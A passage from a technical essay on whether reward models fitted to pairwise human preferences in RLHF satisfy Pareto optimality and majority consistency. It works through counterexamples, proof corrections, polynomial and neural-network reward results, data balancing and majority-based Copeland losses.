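- It must be either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex. (A convex function is one whose slope never decreases.)

For every such loss, some set of candidates and some profile make the rule violate both PO and PMC.

The logistic (Bradley-Terry) loss ln(1 + e^x), the exponential loss e^x and the hinge loss max(0, 1 + x) all meet both conditions. The hinge loss is zero once the preferred candidate leads by at least 1. The strictly convex case also covers losses that rise in both directions, such as the squared loss (1 + x)², which increases as the lead grows beyond 1.

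The first condition excludes losses like max(0, x). Setting θ to zero minimises that loss on any data, so all candidates tie. The second condition excludes a loss that counts reversed pairs, since it isn't convex. Ge and colleagues focus on convex losses because they are easy to minimise in practice.

This is a claim about existence. It does not say that most datasets produce a violation, or how often one should expect it.

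### Three candidates and their near-copies

The counterexample starts with three candidates, each with two features: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A share p of the voters ranks them a ≻ b ≻ c, and the rest rank them c ≻ b ≻ a. With weights θ = (θ₁, θ₂), the rewards are 2θ₁ + θ₂ for a, θ₁ + θ₂ for b, and 0 for c.

Under the logistic loss, the best fit puts b exactly halfway between a and c. The votes split the same way on a against b as on b against c, and by convexity two equal gaps cost less than two unequal gaps with the same sum. Call each gap t. The first feature, with values 2, 1 and 0, already spaces the candidates evenly, so the second feature gets no weight and the best fit is θ = (t, 0). Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

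σ(t) + σ(2t) = 2p

With p = 0.6, t is about 0.27, and the rewards are about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.

Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each candidate. For a small positive ε and some δ between 0 and 1, they place a′ at (2 − ε, 1), b′ at (1 − ε, 1) and c′ at (−ε, δε). From best to worst, the majority ranks the six candidates a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, while the minority ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The two groups disagree on 14 of the 15 pairs and agree only that c′ is better than c.

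A linear reward gives c′ the value ε(δθ₂ − θ₁) and c the value 0, so it ranks c′ above c only if δθ₂ is greater than θ₁. This condition fails at (t, 0). So if the best fit for all six candidates stays near (t, 0), it ranks the one unanimous pair in the wrong order.

Suppose five voters split three to two, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. The best fit is then about θ = (0.22, 0.09). The table compares the rewards from this fit with the rewards from weights that produce each group's ranking, (0.25, 1) for the majority and (−1, 0) for the minority.

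| Candidate | Features | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1.5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 1.475 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 1.25 | −1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 1.225 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.025 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five voters prefer c′ to c, yet the fitted model gives c′ a 49.6% chance of winning that comparison. This violates Pareto optimality (PO). It also violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC), because the majority's ranking is a feasible PMC ranking, but the fitted ranking swaps the last two candidates.

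### Why the best fit stays where it is

To show that the reversal occurs for every sufficiently small ε, Ge and colleagues first set ε to zero, so that each copy is at the same point as its original. Every comparison among a, b and c then appears four times, because each of the two candidates can be the original or the copy. Each of the three pairs of an original and its own copy adds ℓ(0), whatever θ is. The total loss is therefore four times the three-candidate loss plus 3ℓ(0), and the same θ minimises both losses.

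A small increase in ε changes the loss only slightly. The best θ lies in a bounded region, because the voters disagree and any very large gap between rewards produces a high loss for one group or the other. Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result in optimisation, therefore rules out a sudden jump in the best θ. For small enough ε, the best θ stays in the region where θ₁ is greater than δθ₂, and c stays above c′.

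The construction works because ε changes the unanimous pair's influence on the loss without changing which values of θ rank the pair correctly. As c′ moves towards c, that influence shrinks to zero, but the direction from c to c′ stays the same. That direction alone determines which values of θ rank c′ above c.

Other losses may need a different majority. With the hinge loss and p = 0.6, the three-candidate problem has many equally good solutions, including θ = (0, 1), which ranks c′ above c. If p is between 2/3 and 1, θ = (1, 0) is the only solution and the argument holds. Ge and colleagues prove that a suitable p exists for every loss the theorem covers, except those that are lower at some positive x than at zero. Such a loss favours putting the worse candidate ahead, so one voter and two candidates are enough for a violation.

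### A correction to the published proof

The published proof contains a sign error. It uses θ = (1, 1) for the majority's ranking and gives the reward of c′ as (1 − δ)ε, but the reward is actually −(1 − δ)ε, which is below c's reward of 0. Voters with these weights would rank c above c′, so there would be no unanimous preference to violate. For small ε, the fitted ranking would match the majority's exactly.

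The weights (δ/2, 1) produce the ranking that the proof needs. They give c′ a reward of δε/2 and c a reward of 0, and keep the other four candidates in order. With δ = 0.5, they are the weights (0.25, 1) in the table. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof uses an incorrect value of θ and that correcting it establishes the theorem. Hollender and Kraiczy still give the majority's direction as (1, 1) in their summary of the example.

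### Why three candidates are safe and four are not

With three candidates in the plane, a linear reward model can reverse a unanimous preference only if the candidates lie on one line. Otherwise, the model's two weights can produce any two reward differences, and three candidates have only two independent differences. The linear fit is then the same as the unrestricted fit, which ranks candidates by Borda score. Hollender and Kraiczy conclude that with complete comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss, any finite best fit for three non-collinear candidates in the plane satisfies Pareto optimality (PO).

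A fourth candidate has no such freedom, because its reward follows from the other three. In the example with δ = 0.5, where c's reward is 0, the reward of c′ always equals

ε(2r(b) − 1.5r(a))

So if a has a positive reward, c′ can rank above c only if b's reward is more than three quarters of a's. The majority's weights, 1.25 for b and 1.5 for a, meet this condition. But the comparisons show only that these voters prefer a to b, not how small the difference is. The 3–2 splits on the other pairs make b's fitted reward a little over half of a's, which is too low. Raising it enough would worsen the fit on pairs that count for much more.

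Respecting the unanimous preference would barely increase the loss, however. In the five-voter example, all five voters prefer c′ to c, but the reward model with the smallest loss, about 10.19 per voter, ranks c above c′. Requiring c′ to rank at least as high as c would add about 0.007 to that loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy observe that copying a single candidate is enough. If we drop a′ and b′ and make ε very small, the best fit for the remaining four candidates is about (0.20, 0.10), which still ranks c above c′ for every δ below 1.

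### Disagreement as a limit on the weights

If the voters agreed on everything, a linear reward with some parameter vector θ would produce their shared ranking, and scaling θ up would push the logistic loss towards zero. Any θ that reversed a pair would keep the loss at ln 2 or more, so minimizing the loss would never select such a θ.

Disagreement prevents this scaling. When some voters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the loss has a term for each side, and a large reward gap in either direction makes one term large. If the disputed pairs point in enough different directions, every large θ gives a large loss. Hollender and Kraiczy describe this as an implicit limit, or "budget", on the length of θ. Pairs with long difference vectors, and directions in which many pairs point, have more influence on how that length is divided among directions.

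In the five-voter example, the difference between a and c has length 2.24, while the difference between c′ and c has length 0.11. The same θ therefore produces a much larger reward gap on the first pair, and adjusting θ to fit that pair reduces the loss more. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that fitting each comparison requires a suitable gap as well as the right order, and a linear reward has to produce every gap with one set of weights.

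Hollender and Kraiczy isolate the effect with an example that has only one voter, so there is no disagreement, and an explicit limit on θ. In a version with specific numbers, the candidates are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1), and the voter's weights are (0.5, 1). The voter's rewards are 0.5 for a, 0.05 for c and 0 for b, so the voter ranks a first, c second and b third.

Now θ must have length 1. The comparisons of a with b and a with c depend almost entirely on θ₁, so putting nearly all the length there makes both reward gaps as wide as possible. The comparison of c with b barely affects the loss, whichever of them ranks higher. The best θ is about (0.998, 0.056), with a loss of 1.34. It gives c a reward of about −0.09, which ranks c below b, contrary to the only voter's preference. Every θ of length 1 that ranks c at least as high as b has a loss of at least 1.49.

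Without the length limit, the reversal would not occur for these three candidates. A limit on θ is therefore enough to cause it. Disagreement among people is the usual source of such a limit, but penalties on large weights, which developers commonly add to prevent overfitting, also restrict θ. They could produce the same reversal even among people who agree.

### Is the example contrived?

The reversal does not depend on an exact placement of the candidates, although the construction puts c′ very close to c and at a carefully chosen angle. With five voters and δ = 0.5, the reversal still occurs at ε = 0.2, but not at ε = 0.3. By the continuity argument, it also persists under small changes to the candidates' positions or the vote shares.

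Near-copies are also common. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, so the same answer appears with different wording, order or length. They add that annotators' preferences among such variants are often minor and idiosyncratic. A large group of annotators is therefore unlikely to agree unanimously on which of two near-copies is better. Unanimity is easier to imagine when the voters are a handful of written principles.

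The small size of the error is a better reason not to worry. In the five-voter example, c scores only 0.018 higher than c′. Reinforcement learning with β = 5 would lower the odds of c′ against c by about 8%. That would hardly matter if the two responses differed only in style, but it would matter more if a single word turned safe medical advice into dangerous advice. Two such responses could have almost identical embeddings, even though everyone who noticed the word would prefer the same one.

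The problem can also arise without near-copies. The budget explanation suggests that a unanimous preference is at risk whenever few comparisons share its direction or the candidates differ little along it. Nasipuri and colleagues found reversed unanimous preferences when they fitted linear rewards to real annotators' rankings. Halpern and colleagues defend the axiom even if unanimity is rare, because a rule that violates it ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus. I think the counterexample shows only that the standard loss does not protect unanimous preferences. Data are needed to show how often it reverses them in practice.

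### What incomplete feedback changes

The reversal occurs even when the rule has every voter's opinion on every pair, so missing data do not cause it. Using a random sample of those comparisons would not prevent it either, because if each pair is equally likely to appear, the average loss approaches the complete-data loss as the sample grows, and the best fit approaches the same θ. Sparse data would mainly make the violation harder to notice, since nobody could confirm that all the voters preferred c′ to c if each of them judged only one pair.

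Unequal sampling can change the result in either direction. In the five-voter example, the fit would rank c′ above c if the data contained the comparison between them three times as often as each of the others. If that comparison were missing, nothing in the data would favour c′ directly.

A different way of using sparse feedback avoids the reversal. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note that the earlier negative results assume a finite group of voters and a fixed set of comparisons. They instead let the designer choose which pair to show each person and draw new people from a large population. If the designer can find pairs that differ in any desired direction, one answer per person is enough to estimate the average of the voters' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1.

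A reward that uses this average always respects unanimous preferences, because if every voter gives c′ a higher reward than c, the average is also higher for c′. The violation is therefore avoidable even when feedback is sparse. The average can still contradict a majority preference. With the weights in the table, it ranks c′ above c but also b above a, although three of the five voters prefer a.

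## Whether richer reward models or better data restore the axioms

A linear reward reverses a unanimous preference when it has too few weights to fit every pair and few pairs point in the unanimous direction. To prevent this, developers could use a more flexible reward model, or keep the linear one and change the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible models of any fixed size can still violate Pareto optimality, and that suitably balanced data restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards but not pairwise majority consistency.

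### Polynomial rewards

Suppose each candidate has two features, x and y. A linear reward uses only x and y, a quadratic reward can also use x², xy and y², and higher-degree polynomials add more terms. Hollender and Kraiczy prove (Theorem 1) that for every degree d, there are candidates and three voters for which the reward of degree at most d that minimizes the loss violates both PO and PMC, even though the voters' own rewards are linear. The result holds for any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, including the Bradley-Terry loss.

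In the proof, two voters care only about x and the third cares only about y, so all three agree that a candidate with more of both features is better. For quadratic rewards, the proof needs eight candidates, c₀ to c₇, and the voters agree on only one of the 28 pairs, ranking c₀ above c₁.

The construction starts with c₀ and c₁ at the same point, the origin. We ignore the features for a moment and look for the eight rewards with the smallest loss, requiring only that c₀ and c₁ receive the same one. There is exactly one solution once we fix that shared reward at 0. We then choose the features of the other six candidates so that the simple function −x − y gives each its best reward. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the values to two decimals are:

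| Candidate | x (reward for two voters) | y (reward for one voter) | Best reward, −x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ and c₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₂ | 1.27 | −1.54 | 0.27 |
| c₃ | 1.44 | −1.89 | 0.44 |
| c₄ | 1.62 | −2.24 | 0.62 |
| c₅ | 2.79 | −3.58 | 0.79 |
| c₆ | 2.97 | −3.94 | 0.97 |
| c₇ | 3.16 | −4.31 | 1.16 |

No other quadratic does as well as −x − y. Candidates c₂, c₃ and c₄ lie on one line, and c₅, c₆ and c₇ lie on a parallel line. If a second quadratic gave each candidate the same reward as −x − y, the difference between the two would be zero at three points on each line. A quadratic with three zeros on a line is zero along the whole line, so the difference would be a constant multiple of the product of the two lines' equations. The difference must also be zero at the origin, but the product is not, so the constant is zero and the two quadratics are the same.

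The last step moves c₀ to (δ, δ) for a small positive δ. All three voters now prefer c₀ to c₁. But the best quadratic stays close to −x − y, by the same continuity argument as in the linear case, so it gives c₀ a reward of about −2δ and ranks it below c₁. This violates PO. It also violates PMC, because two of the three voters share a ranking that puts c₀ above c₁, and the weights (1, 0) produce that ranking.

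The best reward decreases in a direction that every voter likes. This happens because, from each candidate in the table to the next, x rises and y falls by more. The majority cares about x and wins these comparisons, so the reward has to rise while x + y falls. The votes don't show how much each feature changed. The weights (1, 0) would also put c₂ to c₇ in the majority's order, but they would leave a gap of 1.17 between c₄ and c₅, where the best gap is 0.17.

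For degree d, the construction places d + 1 candidates on each of d parallel lines and adds c₀ and c₁, for a total of d(d + 1) + 2 candidates. It fixes the degree first, then uses too many candidates for a polynomial of that degree to give them arbitrary rewards. A cubic has ten coefficients and can give the eight candidates above any rewards, so its best fit is the unrestricted fit, which ranks by Borda score and therefore satisfies PO. To make a cubic violate PO, the construction uses fourteen candidates.

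Even a reward model with unlimited flexibility would not restore pairwise majority consistency, because it would rank candidates by Borda's rule. In the eight-candidate example, c₀ and c₂ both have a Borda score of 3, so the cubic would leave them tied, although two of the three voters prefer c₂ to c₀.

### Neural networks

Developers do not use polynomials as reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy's Theorem 3 covers small neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's reward is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant, so it consists of flat pieces joined along straight lines, with at most one line per unit.

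By the theorem, for every width of two or more units there is a finite limit on parameter size such that the best network within that limit can violate PO. The loss conditions are the same, and two features and three voters again suffice. The theorem covers only PO, but the example also violates PMC, because two of the three voters again share a ranking that the best network reverses on one pair.

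The proof again relies on a simple function that gives every candidate its best reward. This time the function has parallel folds and gets steeper with each one, so a network needs all its units to reproduce it. Hollender and Kraiczy place so many candidates between the folds that, however another network divides up the plane, at least one of its flat pieces contains three of them. Three points that are not on a line determine a flat piece completely, so every optimal network must slope the same way near the pair split at the end of the proof. That slope gives the higher reward to the candidate that all three voters rank lower.

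The number of candidates needed grows roughly with the cube of the network's width. The formula in the proof gives 27 candidates for a network with two hidden units and 1,683 for one with ten. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that similar failures exist for networks of any fixed depth and width on frozen embeddings, and for transformers of fixed architecture, again with suitable limits on the parameters, but nobody has proved this.

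I read these theorems as showing that the axioms are not guaranteed to hold, not that they will fail in practice. The theorems concern exact minimisers, which gradient descent on a neural network may not reach, and they rely on worst-case positions for the candidates. But even a model large enough to assign any combination of rewards to the training responses would not guarantee the axioms, because PO on those responses does not constrain the rewards for responses the model scores later.

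### Unanimity on comparisons nobody has made

A linear model lets us extend PO to those later responses. A voter with weights v prefers b to a exactly when ⟨v, b − a⟩ is positive. This depends only on the direction of b − a, so we can say that a voter likes or dislikes a direction. The length of b − a affects only the loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy call θ Pareto optimal over the whole space if ⟨θ, x⟩ is positive for every direction x that all the voters like, even if no comparison in the data points in that direction. When at least one such direction exists, θ is Pareto optimal in this sense exactly when it is nonzero and a sum of non-negative multiples of the voters' weight vectors.

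This is stricter than PO on a list of candidates. For example, suppose three voters have weights (0.25, 1) and two have weights (−1, 0). The two groups disagree on every pair of the original three candidates from the linear counterexample, (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the best fit, about (0.27, 0), cannot violate PO on these candidates. But no non-negative mixture of the two groups' weights gives (0.27, 0). The model therefore already has the fault, and scoring the near-copy c′ reveals it.

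### Why uniform comparisons restore PO

Under Theorem 4, any linear reward that minimises the loss is Pareto optimal over the whole space if the data are ideal, meaning that the difference vectors have length 1 and cover all directions evenly. The theorem also requires that at least two voters have different directions and that the loss is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero.

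The argument compares θ with a rotated copy of itself. Because the data look the same from every angle, one voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that voter's weights. For a fixed length, a smaller angle gives a lower loss. Now suppose that every voter likes some direction x of length 1, but ⟨θ, x⟩ is negative. The simplest rotation to use takes θ to its mirror image:

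θ′ = θ − 2⟨θ, x⟩x

The new vector θ′ has the same length as θ. Its inner product with voter i's weights is ⟨θ, vᵢ⟩ − 2⟨θ, x⟩⟨x, vᵢ⟩, which is larger than before because ⟨θ, x⟩ is negative and ⟨x, vᵢ⟩ is positive. So θ′ is closer in angle to every voter's weights and has a lower loss for each voter, which means θ was not the best fit. If ⟨θ, x⟩ is zero, a slight change to x makes it negative and the same argument applies.

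With the Bradley-Terry loss we can find the best direction exactly. If a voter likes x and we write s for ⟨θ, x⟩, the comparison adds ln(1 + e^(−s)), which equals

ln(e^(s/2) + e^(−s/2)) − s/2

The logarithm has the same value for s and −s, so it does not depend on how anyone voted. With uniform data, its total depends only on the length of θ. The remaining terms add up to minus half the inner product of θ with the sum of all the vectors that voters preferred. By symmetry, each voter's preferred vectors sum to the same multiple of that voter's weight vector scaled to length 1. The best θ therefore points along the average of the scaled weight vectors. Ge and colleagues' method for sparse feedback estimates the same average from one answer per person.

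That average also shows why PMC fails. Suppose 60% of voters have weights (1, 0) and 40% have weights (0, 1). Only the direction (1, 0) agrees with the majority on every comparison, but the fit points along (0.6, 0.4), about 34 degrees away, and contradicts the majority on 19% of all possible directions. Hollender and Kraiczy prove in Theorem 5 that PMC fails for every strictly convex loss that meets the conditions of Theorem 4. If the two groups are equal in size, symmetry puts the best θ on the diagonal. Making one group slightly larger moves θ only slightly, but PMC would require it to jump to that group's weights. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt the value of this requirement.

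### Why even coverage is not enough

Uniform directions do not guarantee PO if some difference vectors are longer than others. In Hollender and Kraiczy's Proposition 1, the difference vectors end on an ellipse, and those along the second feature are slightly longer than those along the first. Just over half the voters have weights in the direction (1, 1), and the rest have weights in almost exactly the opposite direction. Hollender and Kraiczy completed the proof with the help of GPT-6.

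Long vectors along the second feature produce large reward gaps, which increase the loss when voters are so divided, so the best fit puts slightly less weight on that feature. If the ellipse is 10% taller than it is wide, θ tilts about one degree away from (1, 1). Every non-negative mixture of the two groups' weights lies on the other side of (1, 1), so even this small tilt takes θ outside the permitted range. The example needs voters who agree on almost nothing. If the fit had been well inside the range, it would have stayed there after a one-degree tilt.

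Hollender and Kraiczy note that Pareto optimality still holds when lengths vary, as long as they come from the same bounded distribution for every direction and every voter.

Theorem 4 also implies PO for some data that are far from uniform. If we stretch the feature space along an axis and shrink the weights to match, the rewards stay the same. So we can stretch uniform unit vectors into an ellipsoid, and the best fit to the resulting data still satisfies PO. In such data, the vectors in the stretched directions are longer and there are more comparisons in those directions, and these two effects cancel. Scaling the vectors back to length 1 would remove only the difference in length and could create a PO violation.

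### What developers could do with their data

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest three steps. The easiest is to divide each difference vector by its length before computing the loss, which leaves every linear voter's preferences unchanged. Developers can then check whether the normalised vectors favour some directions, for example with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. If they do, developers can give more weight to comparisons in neglected directions or, in the worst case, collect new comparisons.

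Other work supports the concern about length. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) splits the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss into the model's prediction error and the distance between the two responses' representations. When two pairs have the same error, the pair with closer representations gets a weaker update. Near-copies have close representations, so the model learns least about the distinctions that were at risk in the linear counterexample. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) had already used PCA in this setting, to break human preferences into components based on a reward model's final linear layer.

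Normalising is easy, but the stretched data show why I would not do it without also checking the directions. Balancing the directions is much harder because an embedding with hundreds of dimensions has far more directions than any data set can cover. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough. They also ask whether an embedding space has any natural standard of balance, and when it is right for developers to override the mix of comparisons that users produce.

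In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Hollender and Kraiczy state that uniform coverage recovers "the axiomatic guarantees" for broad classes of losses. In the revised paper, they claim only Pareto optimality, assume equal lengths, and prove that pairwise majority consistency fails.

### The tradeoff claimed for richer embeddings

Everything so far has kept the features fixed. Dong and colleagues ask what happens when the embedding itself becomes richer, so that the reward model can tell more responses apart. (They cite Hollender and Kraiczy as showing that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can enforce PO and PMC. Hollender and Kraiczy prove no such thing.)

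Their measure is the excess loss, meaning how far a reward's Bradley-Terry loss lies above the lowest loss that any predictor could reach if it knew the true share of votes on every pair. They split it exactly into two parts:

- The embedding loss comes from responses with identical embeddings. The model must treat them alike, so for each pair it can at best match the average vote share over all the pairs it cannot tell apart.
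- The agreement cost is the remaining error, which arises when no single set of rewards reproduces those averages.

Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the votes form the earlier two-thirds cycle: first over second, second over third, third over first. An embedding that keeps only the first feature merges the first and third responses. Against the second response, the first wins two thirds of the votes and the third wins one third, so the average is an even split. Equal rewards fit that average perfectly, so all of the excess loss is embedding loss. An embedding with both features separates the three responses, but the cycle remains. The best fit is still a three-way tie, and all of the excess loss is now agreement cost.

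If we draw both responses in each pair at random, as Dong and colleagues do, the amounts are:

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The richer embedding changes where the error appears, but not its size.

Dong and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound for each part. The bound on the embedding loss is twice the mean squared difference between the true vote shares and the averaged ones, and it can only shrink as the embedding gains dimensions. The bound on the agreement cost depends on how often three random responses form a cycle with clear majorities, and they prove a floor for it that can only rise. From these opposite movements they conclude that the best embedding size lies between the extremes and depends on the data. A similar analysis applies to DPO.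 (Their appendix puts eight times the mean squared difference in the DPO bound instead of twice. That cannot be right, since with the first embedding above it would give 0.148, about four times the actual excess loss.)

I don't think the conclusion follows. Their theorems assume that each larger embedding keeps every distinction the smaller one made. A model can then compute any reward from the larger embedding that it could compute from the smaller one, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. A lower bound can change even when the loss does not. In the example, adding the second feature reduces the combined bound from 0.037 to 0.012, while the true excess loss stays at 0.038.

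They also ran experiments on synthetic data and three real data sets of human preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot dialogues). The embeddings came from pretrained sentence encoders, two different ones for Jester and Sushi. On all of these data sets, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the dimension grew, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. Dong and colleagues plot the curves without giving values, so the size of the effect is unclear.

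The changes in the two parts fit the theory, but the rise in the total needs another explanation if the embeddings were nested. For the reward-model curves, Dong and colleagues used gradient descent to fit one score to each group of indistinguishable responses, and it may have stopped short of the best fit. For the DPO curves, they averaged the trained model's implied rewards within each group without retraining it for each new embedding. A real reward model can do worse with more features because it overfits a small sample, but that is a different problem from cycles among voters.

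They also analyse training the embedding and the reward together while the language model changes. Each round multiplies the current probability of every response by e^(βr). This process guarantees neither a smaller embedding error nor less frequent cycles. It can settle only when all the responses the model still produces have equal rewards, because otherwise the next round would shift the probabilities again. In a synthetic run of ten rounds, the total excess loss rose. The result does not carry over directly to standard RLHF, which penalises drift from one original model, because this setup has no such penalty.

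Excess loss is also a poor indicator of whether the axioms hold. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the agreement cost is zero exactly when the log-odds of the votes sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Ordinary disagreement breaks this condition even when the majorities are consistent. If three voters rank a b c and two rank c b a, the majority wins each pair by 60% to 40%. The log-odds of a over b and of b over c are both 0.41, so the log-odds of a over c should be 0.81, but they are also 0.41. The agreement cost is therefore positive, yet the fitted rewards put the candidates in the majority's order and satisfy PMC. In the five-voter example with near-copies, by contrast, the best fit violates PO even though respecting the unanimous preference would barely raise the loss.

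## Majority-based losses and the Copeland rule

Richer reward models and balanced data do not restore pairwise majority consistency (PMC), because the loss still adds up individual votes, which lets a wide majority on one pair outweigh narrow majorities on others. A more direct fix is to decide each pair by majority vote and fit the rewards to those outcomes. If each candidate can receive any reward, the fitted ranking follows Copeland's rule, which satisfies both PMC and Pareto optimality (PO). If the reward must be linear, the method still satisfies PMC but not PO.

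### Counting each pair once

For a pair a and b, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss adds a term for each side, weighted by its share of the voters:

w(a,b) ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))) + w(b,a) ln(1 + e^(r(a) − r(b)))

The majority-based loss keeps only the winning side's term, at full weight. If more than half of the voters prefer a to b, the pair adds

ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Ge and colleagues analysed this loss for linear rewards. Xiao and colleagues later studied it with free rewards, where each candidate's reward can take any value, and named the method Copeland RLHF.

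Their Lemma 3.5 reuses the Borda proof. The only change is that w(a,b) becomes 1 if a has the majority and 0 if b does, so the first-order condition becomes

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = number of rivals that a beats = Copeland score of a

The rest of the argument depends only on every pair having the same total weight, which is still true. One candidate therefore gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Copeland score is higher.

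The fitted ranking therefore has the properties of Copeland's rule, including PO, PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency.

Suppose three voters rank a above b above c, and two rank b above c above a. The Copeland scores of a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0, so the Copeland ranking is a, b, c, whereas the ordinary loss puts b first.

### When the loss has no minimum

The proof assumes that the loss reaches its minimum at some finite rewards, but in the five-voter profile it does not. With rewards of t, 0 and −t for a, b and c, the loss is 0.75 at t = 1 and 0.013 at t = 5, and it keeps falling towards zero as t grows.

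The same thing happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because the winner has no losses and raising its reward always improves the fit. PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency all concern profiles with a Condorcet winner, so the published proof covers none of the cases these axioms are about.

The conclusion still holds under Ge and colleagues' definition, which lets a rule output a ranking if rewards that produce it bring the loss arbitrarily close to its infimum. Raising a Condorcet winner's reward without limit drives the loss on all its pairs to zero, leaving only the loss among the other candidates. Ranking any rival above the winner makes the loss at least ln 2 higher, so the winner must come first. The same argument gives the rest of the Copeland ranking, because a majority relation without ties always splits into groups, each of which beats everyone in the groups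 below it.

A small penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards guarantees a minimum here, as it does for the ordinary loss. The fitted ranking still follows the Copeland scores, but the penalty determines how far apart the rewards are. In the five-voter profile, the rewards are about 1.76, 0 and −1.76 when λ is 0.1, and about 3.4, 0 and −3.4 when λ is 0.01.

These gaps matter in the reinforcement learning step. With λ at 0.1 and β at 5, a three-to-two vote would multiply the odds of a against b by more than 6,000. Under the ordinary loss, the same vote on a single pair would multiply them by 7.6. Later in their paper, Xiao and colleagues themselves object to a model that gives only the majority's answer after a three-to-two vote, because it ignores the other two voters.

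### Pairs that nobody compared

Xiao and colleagues state their theorem only for complete profiles, and this restriction matters. Suppose three voters rank five candidates as a > b > c > e > d, c > e > d > a > b, and d > a > b > c > e. When every pair is compared, a wins three majority comparisons and no other candidate wins more than two, so a ranks first.

Now suppose the data lack four of the ten pairs: a with c, a with e, b with d, and c with e. In the remaining data, a beats b, b beats c and e, c and e both beat d, and d beats a. The best rewards are 0.69 for b, 0 for a, c and e, and −0.69 for d. b comes first even though all three voters prefer a to b and the data include that comparison. The missing pairs include two of a's wins and one of b's losses.

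Missing pairs do less harm in two other cases. A candidate that beats every rival in the data still ranks first, whichever other pairs are missing. If the observed majorities contain no cycle, the fit agrees with all of them.

When voters split evenly on a pair, neither candidate has a majority, so the pair drops out of the loss as if it were missing. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by assuming either an odd number of voters or an arbitrary tie-break. Counting a tie as half a win for each candidate would also keep the weights equal.

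### Linear rewards keep PMC

By Theorem 3.6 of Ge and colleagues, minimizing the majority-based loss with linear rewards yields the PMC ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. The loss function ℓ must be nondecreasing and fall below ℓ(0) somewhere, but it need not be convex.

The proof multiplies a parameter vector θ that produces the PMC ranking by larger and larger numbers. Since θ puts every pair in the majority's order, every term of the loss approaches its lowest possible value. Any other ranking reverses at least one pair, whose term is then at least ℓ(0), so its total loss cannot get as close to the lowest possible value.

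The majority-based loss avoids the failure in the earlier example with three candidates and their near-copies. The weights (0.25, 1) produce the majority's ranking there, so the loss recovers that ranking and places c′ above c, as all the voters do.

The repair depends on letting θ grow. If θ must have length 1, the best choice for those six candidates is about (0.92, 0.40), which gives c′ a reward of −0.07 and again ranks it below c. A loss below ln 2 would guarantee the right order on every pair, but that requires a θ longer than 50. Penalizing the rewards doesn't change the ranking when rewards are free, but when they are linear, a strong enough penalty on the weights can cause violations of both PMC and PO.

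### Linear rewards lose PO

Theorem 3.7 shows more broadly that every linear rule that uses only the majority relation (a C1 rule) violates Pareto optimality on some profile. These rules include the majority-based loss, as long as it breaks ties consistently.

The proof in Ge and colleagues' appendix uses nine candidates with four features. Candidates p1 to p4 each have a 1 in a different feature and zeros elsewhere, and n1 to n4 are their negatives. The ninth candidate, c\*, has 0.2 in every feature. Five voters produce these majorities:

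- c\* beats everyone.
- Every p beats every n.
- p1 beats p2 and p3, p2 beats p3 and p4, p3 beats p4, and p4 beats p1.
- The n candidates beat one another in the reverse directions.

No linear reward can rank c\* first, for the same reason as in the earlier seven-candidate example, so the rule must rank some outer candidate above c\*.

Whichever candidate that is, some profile with exactly these majorities makes the choice a PO violation. For p2, one such profile has five voters. Two rank the p candidates p1 p2 p3 p4, two rank them p3 p2 p4 p1, and one ranks them p4 p1 p2 p3. Each voter puts c\* second overall and the n candidates at the bottom. Nobody ranks p2 first, so all five voters prefer c\* to p2.

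Ge and colleagues give similar profiles for p1, p3 and p4, and every voter in all of them prefers c\* to the n candidates. The profiles have identical majorities, so a C1 rule must give the same output for all of them. It therefore reverses a unanimous preference in at least one.

The majority-based logistic loss, for example, gives p1 and p2 a reward of about 2.8 each and c\* about 1.9. In the profile above, it ranks p2 above c\* even though all five voters prefer c\*. The votes contain enough information to avoid this, but the loss treats a five-to-zero result the same as a three-to-two result.

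Ge and colleagues' construction has a Condorcet winner but no PMC ranking, because the majorities in the appendix contain a cycle among p1, p2, p3 and p4. Their remark that it has a PMC ranking that no linear reward can produce is therefore wrong, but the proof does not depend on a PMC ranking.

### Why the two papers reach different answers

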